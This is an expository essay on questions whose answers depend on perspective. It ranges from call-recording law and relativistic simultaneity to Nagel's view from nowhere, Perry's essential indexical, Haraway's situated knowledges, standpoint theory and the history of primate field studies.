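# Situated knowledge and questions whose answers depend on perspective

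## What it means for an answer to depend on a perspective

Some questions have the same correct answer whoever asks them, while others have no answer until someone specifies a place, a date, a standard of comparison, a taste or a set of values. Philosophers have argued about this difference since ancient Greece, mostly under the heading of relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* roughly describes relativism as the view that at least some things are beautiful, good or justified only relative to a framework of assessment. A perspective is the position from which someone asks or judges a question, which can be a physical location, a social position or a body of information. An answer that is correct from every perspective is view-independent.

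The question "How old is the Earth?" has an answer that doesn't depend on perspective. The US Geological Survey puts the age at 4.54 billion years, with an uncertainty of less than 1 percent, and that figure is as correct in Lima as in Oslo.

The answer to "Is it legal to record this call?" depends on the jurisdiction, even within the United States. Federal law requires the consent of at least one party, and states may be stricter. About 11 states mainly require the consent of everyone on the line, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in its *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*. In California, which is one of them, a person who records a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties risks a fine of up to $2,500, a jail term, or both, under section 632 of the penal code, reprinted in Justia's *2024 California Code*. New York's definition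 of wiretapping, in the New York State Senate's *Eavesdropping; definitions of terms* (2014), covers only recording by someone other than the sender or receiver, so a New Yorker who secretly records her own call does not commit it. The jurisdiction is a parameter, meaning something that someone must specify before the question has an answer.

The question "Is this flat expensive?" has at least two possible parameters, neighbouring rents and the tenant's income, and people often don't say which they mean. If the rent is 2,000 a month, an agent who compares it with the rents of neighbouring flats may be right to call the flat cheap, and a tenant who earns 2,500 may be right to call it far too expensive. They agree about the rent, which is an invariant, meaning something that stays the same however the parameter is set.

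"Is this soup good?" is harder than the question about the call, because nobody doubts that the call involves a parameter, but philosophers disagree about whether the soup does. The soup's salt content is an invariant, and the obvious candidate for a parameter is the eater's taste. Some philosophers hold that the speaker's taste settles whether "it's good" is true, and others that the taste of whoever is assessing the remark settles it. Still others hold that a soup can be good or bad regardless of what anyone likes.

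### Four kinds of dependence

People say "it depends on your perspective" about four quite different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes the same answer is true from one perspective and false from another. Someone in New York can be right to say "It is raining" while someone in Chicago is right to deny it, and no further fact about the weather would show that either was wrong. The recording laws work the same way.

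In other cases there is one truth and only people's access to it varies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, a room may feel hot to one visitor and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. Access can depend on concepts as well as the senses. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some truths require concepts that only people who share a certain way of life have. The encyclopedia's article on relativism describes such truths as "real but visible only from a certain angle". An outsider may be unable to state them, but they are not false for the outsider.

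Even when a question has only one correct answer, people can also reasonably believe different things about it because they have different evidence. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Scientific Age of the Earth* reports that radiometric dating of rocks shows the Earth is at least 3.8 billion years old. A geologist who had only those dates would be right to say "at least 3.8 billion", while one who also had the lead-isotope calculations for the Earth and meteorites would be right to say 4.54 billion.

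Finally, what a person has reason to do can vary with who that person is. Thomas Nagel gives the standard account in his Tanner Lectures (Nagel (1979), *The Limits of Objectivity*). Suppose Jones and Smith have applied for the same job, so that Jones getting it would be in his interest and against Smith's. If everyone has reason to want what is in his own interest, then Jones has reason to want this outcome and Smith has reason to want it not to happen. Nagel calls such a reason agent-relative, because its general form refers to the person who has it. He calls a reason agent-neutral if its general form does not, as with a reason to reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world. He counts both kinds as objective. Smith can understand why Jones wants the job, and the two may agree on every fact, including that each has the reason he has.

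Rewording a question can move it from one of these situations to another. "Is the room at 19 degrees?" has one answer, and a thermometer is a better guide to it than skin. "Is the room chilly?" may have a different true answer for each person in it. The harmful confusions are usually harder to notice. Someone who says that a young Earth was "true for" people who had no means of dating rocks describes a difference in what it was reasonable to believe as a difference in what was true. Someone who concludes from the quarrel between Jones and Smith that one of them must have misread the situation makes the opposite mistake, looking for a factual error when the two only have different interests. For every theory of perspective, and every dispute that people explain by appeal to perspective, we need to establish which of the four situations is involved.

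### Two flashes of light

In physics, the true answer to a question can depend on perspective, and physicists don't dispute this. Einstein (1905) began the first part of his paper on special relativity by defining what it means for two events to be simultaneous. In his theory, whether two events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, which is a system of positions and times belonging to an observer in steady motion.

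Put two lamps, A and B, one light-millisecond apart. That is the distance light covers in a thousandth of a second, about 300 kilometres. In the frame in which the lamps are at rest they flash at the same moment. So the separation in time, Δt (B's time minus A's), is 0, and the separation in space, Δx, is 1 light-millisecond. A second observer travels from A towards B at 0.6 of the speed of light. The Lorentz transformation, the rule for converting times and positions from one frame to another, gives the separations in that observer's frame:

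Δt' = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²)

Δx' = γ(Δx − vΔt)

Here v is the observer's speed, c is the speed of light, and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1/√0.64 = 1.25. Then Δt' = 1.25 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.75 milliseconds, and Δx' = 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 light-milliseconds. The minus sign means B flashed first. For an observer traveling the other way at the same speed, v changes sign and A flashed first.

| Observer | Time from A's flash to B's (ms) | Distance apart (light-ms) | c²Δt² − Δx² |
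|---|---|---|---|
| At rest relative to the lamps | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Moving from A towards B at 0.6c | −0.75 | 1.25 | −1 |
| Moving from B towards A at 0.6c | +0.75 | 1.25 | −1 |

It is tempting to put this down to the time light takes to reach each observer. That would make it a case of unequal access to one truth, and the observers could restore agreement by correcting for the delay. They cannot. OpenStax's *The Lorentz Transformation* works a similar example with lamps at the two ends of a 26-metre railway carriage that passes a bystander at half the speed of light. If the lamps flash together for the bystander, they flash about 43 billionths of a second apart for a passenger. OpenStax is explicit that this is the gap between the flashes themselves, and not between the moments when their light arrives. (The example also suggests why nobody noticed before physicists went looking.)

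The last column of the table shows the interval, c²Δt² − Δx², which is an invariant. The physicist Scott Hughes defines an invariant in his MIT lecture notes as a quantity whose value all observers agree on, and he proves that the interval is one (Hughes (2024), *Spacetime, simultaneity, and the consequences of Lorentz*). Substituting the two transformation formulas into c²Δt'² − Δx'² makes the cross terms cancel and leaves the original c²Δt² − Δx² multiplied by γ²(1 − v²/c²), which equals 1 by the definition of γ. Hughes and OpenStax both write the interval with its signs reversed, which would make the value for the two lamps +1 but doesn't affect the invariance.

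The interval also determines whether the order of two events depends on the frame. If B flashes 2 milliseconds after A instead of at the same moment, the interval is 4 − 1 = 3. The observer travelling from A towards B then finds that A flashes first by 1.25 × (2 − 0.6) = 1.75 milliseconds, and no observer moving slower than light finds B first. As Hughes explains, the order of two events can differ between frames only if nothing, not even light, could have travelled from one to the other. Whether "which lamp flashed first?" has a view-independent answer therefore depends on the pair of flashes, and every observer agrees on which pairs have one.

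A question can therefore have an exact answer in every frame without having a view-independent one. An observer who travels from A towards B at 0.6c and reports a gap of half a millisecond is wrong, and the observer at rest can point out the mistake, because each can calculate what the other should measure.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues in *Three Kinds of Relativism* that Einstein made a discovery about the world, not about the meaning of a word. Earlier speakers used "simultaneous" for a relation between two events, but the world turned out to contain only a relation among two events and a frame, with no frame privileged. ("It is raining" required no such discovery, since people have always known that they mean rain at some place and time.) Boghossian doubts that morality can follow the same pattern. "Slavery is wrong" condemns slavery, while "Slavery is wrong relative to moral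 code M" only states what follows from M, and a slaveholder could accept it without embarrassment. If he is right, physics loses nothing when simultaneity is made relative to a frame, but a moral judgment made relative to a code no longer does what moral judgments are for. The example of the flashes proves that a question can have exact answers without having a view-independent one, but it is not evidence that taste or ethics works that way.

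### Uncertainty is something else

Geologists estimate that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old, with an uncertainty of about one percent, or 45 million years. The Earth's age is the same for everyone, so at most one value in that range is correct, and better measurement would narrow the range.

A rough way to tell whether a question is uncertain or missing a parameter is to imagine putting it, exactly as worded, to someone who knows all the relevant facts. If she is asked how old the Earth is, she gives a number. If she is asked whether it is legal to record a call, with no call specified, she still has to ask where the parties are, even though she knows every statute. More information removes uncertainty, but no amount of research into recording law in general will supply a missing parameter such as the parties' location.

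Real cases often combine uncertainty about the value of a parameter with disagreement about what the parameter is. The Reporters Committee describes a reporter in Virginia, where one party's consent is enough to record a phone call, who records someone in Maryland, where everyone's is needed. She breaks no Virginia law but may be liable under Maryland's. If she doesn't know where the other person is, she can ask. But asking won't settle which location is the parameter, because some courts apply the law of the place where the recording device is, and others the law of the place where the recorded person is. The Committee sensibly advises journalists to assume that the stricter law applies, which she can do without waiting for the courts to agree.

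### "It depends" and "anything goes"

Anyone who says that an answer depends on a parameter must say what the parameter is, and once it is fixed, most answers are wrong. For example, whether people may secretly record their own confidential calls depends on the state, so someone who does this in California cannot use its legality in New York as a defense.

Some parts of an answer can stay the same while others vary. State laws on recording conversations differ, but the Reporters Committee notes that in every state it is almost always illegal to record a conversation if you are not a party to it, have nobody's consent and could not naturally overhear it. Recording is generally legal when all the parties consent. States differ on the cases in between, so "it depends" would be bad legal advice for someone asking about bugging a stranger's bedroom, which falls outside that range.

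"Anything goes" is closer to global relativism, the view that everything is relative. A well-known problem with this view is that if everything is relative, then so is the view itself, and its defenders have no grounds for expecting anyone who starts from a different framework to accept it. Local relativism avoids this objection because it limits the claim to an area such as taste or ethics, and so does not apply to itself. It is also much more common among philosophers now.

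Donna Haraway and Thomas Nagel have shaped the discussion of how far anyone can get away from a perspective, and neither thinks that all views are equally good. Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, calls the claim to see everything from nowhere the "god trick". She brings the same charge against relativism, which she calls "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally" (Haraway (1988), *Situated Knowledges*). She argues instead for situated knowledge, which is partial, comes from a particular location, and belongs to people who can be held accountable for it. Nagel treats objectivity as a method in which a person steps back from her view of the world and forms a new conception that includes the old view as part of its subject matter. Repeating this step leads towards what he later named the view from nowhere. He also thinks the method has limits, because points of view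 are part of reality and some of what they contain is harder to understand from a more detached position.

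## Nagel's view from nowhere and its limits

Nagel applies the word "objective" primarily to beliefs and knowledge. He calls truths objective only in a derived sense, because people can come to understand them by stepping back. At the start of his Tanner Lectures, he explains that someone who has stepped back treats her old view as an appearance that the new conception can confirm or correct.

The method does not always work, and much of Nagel's writing on the subject is about the cases where it fails. People who use "the view from nowhere" to mean perfect neutrality usually leave those cases out.

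### Three steps to a world without a viewer

The method has worked extremely well in physics. Nagel divides it into three steps in the lectures and repeats them in his 1986 book, *The View from Nowhere*.

When an iron stove feels hot, the first step is to notice that the stove causes the feeling by acting on a hand, which is itself part of the physical world. The second is to notice that the property that causes the feeling also melts butter and boils water, and would do so with nobody in the kitchen. The property can therefore exist without the feeling, and need not resemble it. The third step is to form a conception of the property that doesn't depend on how it appears to humans or to any other perceiver. Physicists conceive of the stove's heat as the motion of its atoms.

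The third step leaves out colours, smells, tastes and felt warmth, which philosophers call secondary qualities. Primary qualities such as size, shape and mass remain, and physicists describe them mathematically. Nagel thinks that creatures with very different senses could share this understanding if they were rational and could follow the mathematics.

Bernard Williams called such a picture the "absolute conception" of the world in a 1978 book on Descartes. John Cottingham, in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*, traces the idea to a dilemma about knowledge. Knowledge is about a reality that exists independently of the knower. But if she describes that reality, she only adds her own representation of it to other people's. If she says only that it is whatever all the representations represent, she tells us nothing about it. Descartes relied on God to guarantee that some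 human ideas fit the world. Williams rejected that guarantee and relied on science. He thought investigators who start from different places can converge on one scientific description because none of its concepts reflects a merely local interest, taste or peculiarity of the senses.

Williams also set a demanding requirement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the absolute conception must "nonvacuously explain" how both it and the various perspectival views are possible. Without such an explanation, a physicist who called everyone else's view partial would have no answer to someone who said the same of hers. Hilary Putnam illustrates the idea in one of his Gifford Lectures, *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. Elmer looks down from a hilltop at Ermintrude, and each looks tiny to the other. Anyone who knows their sizes, their positions and the laws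 of optics can work out why. Similarly, each observer of the two flashing lamps could calculate what the others would measure.

### What the method leaves behind

Physicists arrived at this picture by treating the look and feel of things as part of the mind rather than the physical world. The heat a person feels from a stove is not a property of the stove, but the person does feel it, and a complete account of reality would have to include that experience.

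Some philosophers try to fit experience into the physical picture by analysing it as behaviour, or as a state that has certain causes and effects. Nagel thinks these analyses leave out the experience they set out to explain. He still proposes studying the mind objectively, but with a different kind of objectivity, in which a person thinks of her own point of view as one among many, while still thinking of all of them as points of view. By observing animals that have a sense humans lack, researchers might even work out how the qualities of that sense relate to one another without ever having the experiences.

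Nagel says that even with a very complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, we would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it, because we can't imagine the taste from the inside. So either the taste isn't real, which Nagel finds absurd, or objective understanding leaves out part of reality. He concludes that an objective conception of the world is false unless it includes an acknowledgment that it is incomplete.

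Nagel argues that the limits of objectivity are no reason to stop trying to be objective. He compares stopping to giving up axioms in mathematics because they can't be complete. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question of arithmetic, but mathematicians kept their axioms because they can prove so much with them.

The opposite mistake is to keep stepping back when there is nothing more to learn that way, and to treat the result as a discovery. Nagel calls this false objectification and credits the warning to Nietzsche. Someone who insists that a thermometer must settle whether a room is chilly, whatever the people in it feel, is probably making this mistake. In ethics, a person can make it by treating her own tastes as cosmic values, or by surveying human life from so far away that she finds no values in it and concludes that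 nothing matters. Nagel replies that someone who draws this last conclusion has discarded evidence, since the way things matter to particular people is part of what an objective view has to make sense of.

Nagel has no rule for telling in advance where the method will stop working. He advises looking for the kind of objectivity that suits the subject, and accepting that even the right kind may not capture everything about it. In the 1986 book, he asks people to let the urge to objectify exist alongside the inner perspectives that they can neither discard nor absorb into an objective account. He adds that they won't always be able to reconcile the two.

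### Which of these people is me?

A complete description of the world from no point of view would cover everyone who has ever lived and every experience they had. It would include Thomas Nagel, with his time of birth and his parents, but a reader could not learn from it whether she was Thomas Nagel. Nagel found this puzzling in his own case. That he is TN (as he calls himself) looks like a fact, because a description without it seems to leave something out. Yet it seems that a world with no centre could not contain such a fact.

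The missing information affects what people do. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry recalls pushing his cart around a supermarket counter, following a trail of sugar to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped searching only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

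Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in that explanation. If he had come to believe "John Perry is making a mess", he would have looked in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". In another version of the story, he sees himself in a mirror without recognising himself and says "he is making a mess". His belief is true and about the right man, but he speeds up instead of stopping.

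Times and places raise the same problem. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon until he realises that it starts *now*. Two lost campers may accept everything in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

More information would help the campers, but Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who already know every proposition that is true in their world, because they know exactly which possible world it is. (Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so believing one means believing that you live in a world in the set.) One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and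 so be unable to tell where they are viewing it from. John Rawls asks people to imagine a milder ignorance of the same sort in his original position, where they choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be.

Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and that no proposition captures such knowledge. Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that people express with "I am making a mess".

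Both accounts support Nagel's premise that someone could know everything in a centreless description and still not know who she is. Neither gives any reason to think the world contains an extra, private ingredient, and Perry says he believes "only in a common actual world". "I am making a mess" is true when Perry says it and false when the next shopper does, just as "It is raining" can be true in New York and false in Chicago. The truth of the first sentence depends on who is speaking, and a reader can't learn from the centreless description which speaker she is.

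Some philosophers think even this gives too much importance to the word "I". In a 2013 book, Cappelen and Dever called the entire topic an illusion. Perry has since replied, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* describes his reply as devastating.

Nagel's own solution in the lectures also does without a private fact. He holds that every person contains an "objective self", the subject that forms the centreless conception and regards TN as just one more inhabitant of the world. When Nagel thinks "I am TN", he recognises that this subject also sees the world through TN's eyes. He says that this fact is not irreducibly first-person, so a centreless world can include it. He uses stronger wording in the 1986 book, where he calls it "a further truth" in addition to the most detailed description of TN's history and experiences (quoted in The New York Review of Books).

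### What should I do?

A person often needs to know who she is to tell what she has reason to do, but sometimes she doesn't. Suppose, Nagel says, that you and a stranger are both injured, you have one dose of painkiller, and his pain is much worse than yours. You should give it to him. The reason is agent-neutral, so who has the dose makes no difference, and you should both agree that it goes to whoever is in more pain.

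Suppose someone badly wants to become a first-rate pianist. She has a reason to practise, which may be as strong as her reason to want a headache to go away. Everyone has a reason to want her headache to stop, but other people have little reason to care whether she practises. Nagel offers an explanation that he admits is rough. He says a headache is bad whatever anyone's values are, while the piano matters to her because she has made it her aim. Others can understand her reason from outside, but they can't accept it as their own unless they adopt the ambition too. They do have reason to care that she has the freedom and means to lead her own life, but that is different from caring about each thing she does with it.

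Nagel doesn't think people can understand every reason even to this extent. He grants that people who want to run 26 miles without stopping are not irrational, but says their reasons make sense only within a system of values that is alien to him and that he hopes will remain so.

Agent-relative reasons can lead two people who agree about morality to different answers. Suppose Ana and Beth each have a daughter who is singing tonight, at the same hour but in different halls, and each girl has asked her mother to come. Neither mother has anything more urgent to do. (The example needs this condition because Nagel's lectures are about what reasons people have, not how to weigh them.) When they ask "What should I do tonight?", the right answer is to go to the north hall for Ana and the south hall for Beth. They agree about the concerts and accept the same principle, that a parent has reason to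 support her own child. If Ana told Beth to come to the north hall because that was "the right answer", she would be misapplying that principle.

The right answer to "What should I do?" depends on who is asking, but not on who is judging the answer. Ana, Beth and a passing stranger should all agree that Beth ought to go to the south hall. The example therefore does not support relativism about truth, which Nagel later attacked in *The Last Word*.

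A utilitarian could object that Nagel recognizes too many reasons. If the world would be no better for the pianist's learning the Beethoven sonatas, perhaps she has no reason to learn them and should try to lose the desire. Nagel accepts that this position is consistent, but it depends on wanting to remove perspective from value as far as possible, and he finds no basis for that aim. He doesn't offer a proof that the utilitarian is wrong or think he needs one, because in his view people choose between principles by asking which is most reasonable given everything else they are fairly confident of.

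Nagel is much less confident about rules against harming people. In his example, your friends are badly hurt in a car accident on a deserted road. The only car nearby belongs to an old woman who has panicked and locked herself in a bathroom, leaving her small grandchild with you. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted the child's arm. Twisting it would be a smaller evil than failing to get your friends to a hospital, but most people feel a strong reason not to do it. The reason is agent-relative because it applies to your twisting the arm yourself and doesn't oblige you to give up as much to stop someone else from twisting one.

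Nagel explains its force by what it means to aim at something. If you aim at the child's pain, you have to let the pain guide you and twist harder if it doesn't hurt enough, although pain ought to guide people away from it. From outside, the world would be better if you twisted the arm, but from your position as the one acting, you would be doing something terrible. Nagel thinks that everyone has both standpoints and that the dilemma has "no natural resolution". So for some moral questions, he doesn't claim to know how one person should combine the two standpoints, let alone how two people should.

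### Objections and replies

Williams admired Nagel's 1986 book but was puzzled by one of its central claims, that "reality is not just objective reality". In his review, *A Passion for the Beyond* (1986), he pointed out that Nagel treats objectivity as a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. It is hard to see how a style of understanding could divide reality into an objective part and the rest.

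The lectures contain an answer to Williams. If things are objective only in the sense that people can understand them by the method, the claim is just that the method doesn't let people understand everything. This makes the claim more modest than it sounds. There is one world, which contains both the cockroach and the way eggs taste to it, and the limit is on how anyone else can know about that taste.

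In April 1987 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected to Nagel that a description can leave something out without that thing being an extra item in reality. Someone could study the windows, bread and traffic of Paris for years and still be surprised by what it feels like to be there, but nobody would conclude that the world contains an additional thing, the subjective side of Paris. An objective description of the universe would also not mention that this moment is *now*, yet few people find it puzzling for long that it is now ten past four. The reviewer suspected that "I am TN" (Thomas Nagel) reflects a similar peculiarity of language.

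The reviewer seems to be right about "I" and "now." Perry explains why people need such words to act, without positing anything extra in the world. Nagel says in the lectures that the linguistic diagnosis is mistaken, but he offers the objective self instead of arguing the point.

The Paris example is less of a problem for Nagel. The newcomer is surprised by her own experience of the city, which is as real as the windows but is a fact about her, not Paris. Nagel can therefore say that the example relies on experience, which he claims an objective description omits. The reviewer could still ask whether an experience is something more than a brain state, or only a brain state that its owner knows in a second way. Nagel doesn't claim to have settled this. He expects the answer to require new concepts, and the review quotes his estimate of when they will arrive: "probably not for centuries".

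Some also doubt that anyone can reach the absolute conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the sociologist Harry Collins, based mainly on the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. To know whether a detector works, physicists must know whether its results are correct, but to know that, they must already know whether it works. Collins held that careers, interests and social pressures help to break this circle, so the results never reflect the world alone. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that scientists break it with good reasons, for example by calibrating their instruments and ruling out sources of error. Physicists have since detected the waves and now accept that they exist, which supports Franklin's view that such disputes can end reasonably but doesn't prove that the resulting theory is free of every human perspective.

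Williams's defence was that theories as powerful as ours must represent, in some way, how the world really is. That is plausible, but the encyclopedia notes that people can make successful predictions without getting things absolutely right, so success alone can't show that a theory belongs to the absolute conception.

Putnam's criticism goes deeper, because it would apply even to a finished science. A physicist with a perfect theory might predict every sound people utter and every mark they print in physics textbooks without explaining why any of those sounds and marks describe something. Unless they do, they are not views of the world, so she could not meet Williams's requirement in the language of physics. Williams partly conceded this, and came to say that the absolute conception would help to explain *to us* how we can grasp it, though not necessarily to alien investigators. Putnam replied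 that the explanation would then belong to our local perspective. He also questioned whether the absolute conception should leave out colours. On one account he cites, a surface is green if it reflects little red light relative to light of other colours, which is a fact about surfaces and light, not viewers.

Putnam's main argument is a stronger objection to Williams than to Nagel, who had already said in 1979 that forming an objective conception of the physical world seems to resist physical analysis. Nagel also doesn't claim that anyone sees from nowhere, the claim Haraway attacks. He only needs to compare one conception with the next. Someone who realises that her cold hands make the stove feel hotter than it is, and corrects for it, understands the stove better than before, even if nobody ever completes physics.

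## Haraway's situated knowledges

Donna Haraway trained as a biologist before she became a historian of science. Her 1988 essay grew out of a commentary she gave at a 1987 philosophy meeting in San Francisco on a book by the feminist philosopher Sandra Harding. Its puns, insults and science fiction make it hard to read, but its central argument is fairly simple. Everyone has only a partial view from a particular position, so people can check an observer's report better when they know where she stood and what she observed with.

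### The two positions Haraway rejects

Haraway objects to the god trick because critics have no one to question when a description seems to come from nobody. She says that in the United States of the 1980s, white men could pass for observers with no position, while other people had a "point of view" that counted against them as bias. She also connects the trick with military power, because satellites and weapons systems are supposed to let their owners see everything without being seen.

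Haraway was at first drawn to the opposite position, strong social constructionism. Its defenders, many of them sociologists of science, treated scientific facts as products of persuasion and power. This view seemed useful to feminists facing hostile claims about women's biology, but it could be used equally well against any claim, including the claim that women are oppressed. Haraway complains that it also gave feminists "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics", since there is little point in studying physics if it is only a text.

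Haraway wants to keep an idea from each side: that all knowledge has a history and comes from particular people, and that some accounts of the real world are still more faithful than others. She admits that these ideas are in tension, and she spends the rest of the essay trying to uphold both.

### Why vision is the model

People often use sight as a metaphor for detached knowledge, as when they speak of an overview. Haraway keeps the metaphor but asks how seeing works. She describes walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with few retinal cells for colour and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. She and the dog each have a visual system that picks up some differences and misses others, so neither sees the world independently of a point of view.

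Machines also select what they show. Haraway discusses the brilliant colour photographs of the outer planets in a book for the centenary of the National Geographic Society. A probe sent back digital signals, and people on Earth assembled them into images and enhanced the colours, though a reader may take the results for what she would see from a spaceship window. This doesn't make the photographs false, but she needs to know how people made them before she can tell which features belong to Jupiter and which to the processing.

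This is the point of Haraway's slogan that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". For example, an X-ray of an injured wrist shows the bones clearly and the ligaments hardly at all. A radiologist who knows this can trust what the X-ray shows about a fracture without wrongly concluding that the ligaments are intact, as someone who took it for a complete picture of the wrist would.

Haraway connects being locatable with being answerable, and she calls a claim irresponsible if nobody can be called to account for it. Suppose researchers report only that "baboons live under male rule". A critic can't tell which observations support the claim. If they report that two people watched one troop for a season and recorded the fights between adult males, the critic can ask about the females, the other seasons and the other troops. When Haraway asks observers to state their location, she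 is therefore asking for the information that makes criticism possible, and merely confessing to a bias doesn't provide it.

### One world, seen from different places

Haraway calls relativism the "perfect mirror twin" of the claim to see everything. Someone who declares all positions equal has no need to examine any of them, including their own, and so escapes questioning as completely as someone who claims to have no position. She equally opposes adding all the perspectives together, because the sum would be another view from everywhere, and whoever did the adding would use their own language and their own rules about what to leave out. She instead recommends partial connection, in which people in different places compare, translate and criticise one another's accounts without pretending to be one another.

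So the essay does not support the idea that each asker has a separate truth. In most of Haraway's examples, people have different access to the same world. *Feminist Epistemologies*, a textbook chapter from Seneca Polytechnic, says that there may well be universal truths, but humans cannot perceive them from nowhere.

Haraway refuses the label "realism" because she thinks realists treat the world as passive material to be described. She prefers to think of the world as an agent, like Coyote, the trickster in Native American stories of the Southwest. This is clearly right in the social sciences, since people react to being studied. It is less clear what the idea adds in geology, where a rock's agency seems to amount to its capacity to surprise geologists, which a realist would accept.

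### Standpoint theory and strong objectivity

Even if every view is partial, some may be better than others for a given purpose. Haraway thinks there is good reason to trust views from below, meaning those of people with little power, because such people are less likely to fall for the god trick. She shares this idea with the standpoint theorists, who took it from Marx. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* explains that Hegel suggested a slave understands the relation of master and slave better than the master does, and that Marxists later said the same of workers and capitalists.

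The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock applied the argument to women in 1983. She argued that because women did most of the work of raising children and caring for bodies, they could see where social arrangements failed to meet people's needs, while the men they looked after did not have to notice. Hartsock quotes a novel in which a woman cleans the toilet that three males use and reflects that this work keeps her in touch with necessity. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about African American women who worked as domestic servants. White employers pictured such a woman as a "mammy" who was faithful, obedient and devoted to their family. The servant had to know that picture to keep her job, but she also knew what her own life was like. Collins called a person in this position an "outsider within".

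Harding argues that scientists are good at catching biases on which they differ, because a colleague will object, but bad at catching those they all share. She therefore wants them to examine their own community's assumptions as critically as their data, and to begin from the lives of people the community has left out. She calls this "strong objectivity" and says it must be guided by values of social justice. She mocks the researcher who tries to see from no particular place as "Mr. Nowhere".

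Few philosophers of science would now defend the idea of a view from nowhere. In *Values and Objectivity*, Koskinen reports that philosophers almost unanimously reject two older accounts of objectivity, which equate it with either faithfulness to facts or freedom from values. They disagree more about what should replace these accounts.

Critics object that standpoint theorists grant authority automatically, so that a woman is right about women because she is a woman. The theorists reply that a standpoint differs from a social position. Anyone in a social position has its perspective, but people achieve a standpoint only by working together to understand and change the arrangements they live under. Men can help, and many women never take part. Haraway goes further, warning that the views of the subjugated are not "innocent", that outsiders romanticise them, and that they need as much criticism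 as any others. She also denies that there is a single feminist standpoint.

The reply answers the charge as stated, but it raises the question of who decides that someone has achieved a standpoint. If the sign of achievement is agreeing with the theory, then no one's disagreement can count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* usefully requires a standpoint theorist to state, among other things, which subjects the advantage covers, what produces it and whom it is an advantage over. A car mechanic easily meets this requirement, because repairing cars teaches her more than her customers know about what is wrong with their cars, but doesn't make her an authority on unrelated subjects. Similarly, a wheelchair user who can't enter a building because of its steps learns something about the building that people who can climb them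 missed, but learns nothing special about its foundations.

### What the baboon watchers missed

Near the end of her essay, Haraway points to the study of monkeys and apes as a model of situated knowledge. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who took part in changing the field, describes in more detail how it changed. Her account is a good test of how much a researcher's position matters.

Savanna baboons were the first monkeys that scientists studied extensively in the wild. According to Hrdy (1990), in *Raising Darwin's Consciousness*, the early observers described a troop run by a hierarchy of adult males, in which high rank gave males access to females. They described the females as too busy with their infants to affect the group. As late as 1977, the anthropologist Lionel Tiger wrote that primate females seem "biologically unprogrammed to dominate political systems". The observers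 had some innocent reasons for watching males, who were larger, noisier and easier to tell apart. But they also measured success by counting copulations, so they usually recorded what males and females did together only when the female was in heat.

The picture changed when researchers such as Jeanne Altmann and Barbara Smuts learned to recognise individual females and followed them for long periods. Females were the permanent members of the troop, while a male moved on every four or five years. The females had a stable hierarchy, in which a daughter usually took her rank from her mother. Smuts watched females through every stage of their reproductive cycle and found that each stayed close to one or two of the eighteen or so adult males, even while pregnant or nursing. These males did little active childcare. An observer would see a male interact with an infant about once every nineteen hours,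 but a friendly male nearby may have kept other baboons from attacking the infant.

Unlike the baboon watchers, who had failed to collect the evidence, scientists studying female mating had plenty of it but didn't ask what it meant. *Empathy, Polyandry, and the Myth of the Coy Female* (Hrdy, 1986) traces the modern idea of the sexually reluctant female to 64 experiments on fruit flies that Angus Bateman published in 1948. He found that 21 percent of males fertilised no female, while only 4 percent of females had no offspring, and that the most successful male had nearly three times as many offspring as the most successful female. He concluded that a male always gains from another mating and a female hardly ever does, and he extended this to nearly all animals, including humans.

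Field workers kept seeing things that didn't fit. In 1975 a team reported that after they vasectomised male blackbirds, the females in their harems went on laying fertile eggs. The first langur, an Indian monkey, that Hrdy saw was a female leaving her group to solicit males in an all-male band. Hrdy's Harvard training gave her no way to make sense of it. She had gone to India to study why male langurs kill infants, and she adopted the explanation that a newcomer who kills another male's infant can mate with the mother sooner. A female could expect such an attack about every 27 months. As Hrdy came to identify with the mothers, she began to ask what they could do about it. One possible answer was to mate with several males, which would leave each unsure whether the infant was his and so less likely to harm it.

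Observation showed that females do this, but the reasons are harder to establish. Hrdy listed eight possible explanations. Her own has held up well. Discover's *Maternal Instincts* quotes Robert Trivers, the biologist who advised her at Harvard and at first dismissed the idea, as saying that it has "worn well", and *On the evolution of sexual receptivity in female primates* treats the manipulation of paternity as a prominent defence against infanticide. But Borries reported in *What Hanuman langur males know about female reproductive status* that male langurs copulated more often with fertile females than with pregnant ones. Females may hide the exact day of ovulation but not every sign of their reproductive status.

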